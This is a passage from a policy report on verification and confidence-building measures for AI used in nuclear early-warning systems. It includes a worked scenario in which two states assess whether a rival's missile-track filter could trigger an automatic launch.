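- **Observed exercises.** Foreign officers could watch warning staff handle a simulated alarm, with invented data and the screens covered. They would see how many people take part and how long they spend checking. The host could stage a better performance than usual, so repeated visits at short notice would be worth more.
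- **Digital fingerprints.** A state could give its rival a short code calculated from the software, which would change if anyone altered the program but would not reveal what it does. After an incident, investigators could confirm that the version they were examining was the one the state had registered. The fingerprint would not prove that the state had been running that version.
- **Domestic reviewers.** Legislators or independent experts with security clearance could examine the system and publish a short conclusion. A rival would have to trust them, which is easier if they have criticised their own government before.

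Horowitz thinks the easiest measures might be modern equivalents of the electronic locks on nuclear weapons, which improve safety without making a weapon more capable. He adds that it is still unclear how this would work technically for AI.

A government could also reduce the danger from bad software without verifying the software. If crews need hours to prepare missiles for launch, for example because the warheads are stored separately, leaders have time to discover that an alarm is false. Gryazin recommends such "de-alerting" because it preserves decision time. De-alerting is easier to observe than code and hard to fake, but a state that fears a surprise attack would be reluctant to do it.

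### A warning system in the news

Suppose country A adds AI to its early-warning system. Like the American software that Agahi describes, the program discards false missile tracks. Officers still judge every remaining alert. A tells nobody, and months later a newspaper in country B reports that A is "using AI to detect nuclear attacks".

B's analysts do not know whether the program filters data or can set off a launch. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop feared that governments in this position would assume the worst, including an automatic launch system connected to the warning sensors. B's analysts put the chance of such a system at 20%. B is considering a precaution, such as dispersing its mobile missiles. In invented units like those in the earlier discussion of worst-case planning, an automatic launch system would do 20 units of harm to an unprepared B. Dispersal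 would prevent all of that harm but cause 2 units of its own, so it is worthwhile if the chance of such a system is above 10%.

If A responds only by pledging that humans will decide, B's estimate falls to about 18%, and B still disperses its missiles. A's satellites detect the launchers leaving their bases, which gives A's officers a reason to take the next alarm more seriously. If A instead lets B's officers watch an exercise like the one in the earlier example, the estimate falls to about 6%, and B leaves its missiles where they are.

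If A had given advance notice of the program, B's analysts could have compared the newspaper story with A's own description, and they would not have had to wonder why A had kept the program secret. Agreed definitions would have made that description more precise. If both governments had used "filter" to mean software that only removes false tracks, B could have asked directly whether A's program did anything else.

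Exchanges on testing would address a different fear, that the filter is what A says it is but works badly. B's experts could ask whether officers ever see the discarded tracks, and how the officers perform when the program is wrong. A fail-safe review might find that the filter tends to misjudge missiles on unusually low paths, and A could then correct it. That would make both countries safer, but B would not know unless A published something about the review.

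A year later, the filter mistakes one of B's research rockets for a missile, and A's officers realise the error before alerting their leaders. If A reports the incident, B learns that the software makes mistakes, which is worrying, but also that people in A's warning centre overruled it, which is evidence that A does not launch automatically. B can also start announcing its research rockets in advance. If the officers had been less certain, they could have used a hotline to ask B what it had launched and where it would land.

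A promise not to attack command systems would matter most in a serious crisis. State B's cyber forces might want to feed false data to State A's warning filter so that it discards detections of real missiles. If A's officers suspect this, they can no longer trust an empty screen and may even treat it as a sign of attack. Even if B sincerely promised to leave the system alone, A would have no reliable way to check.
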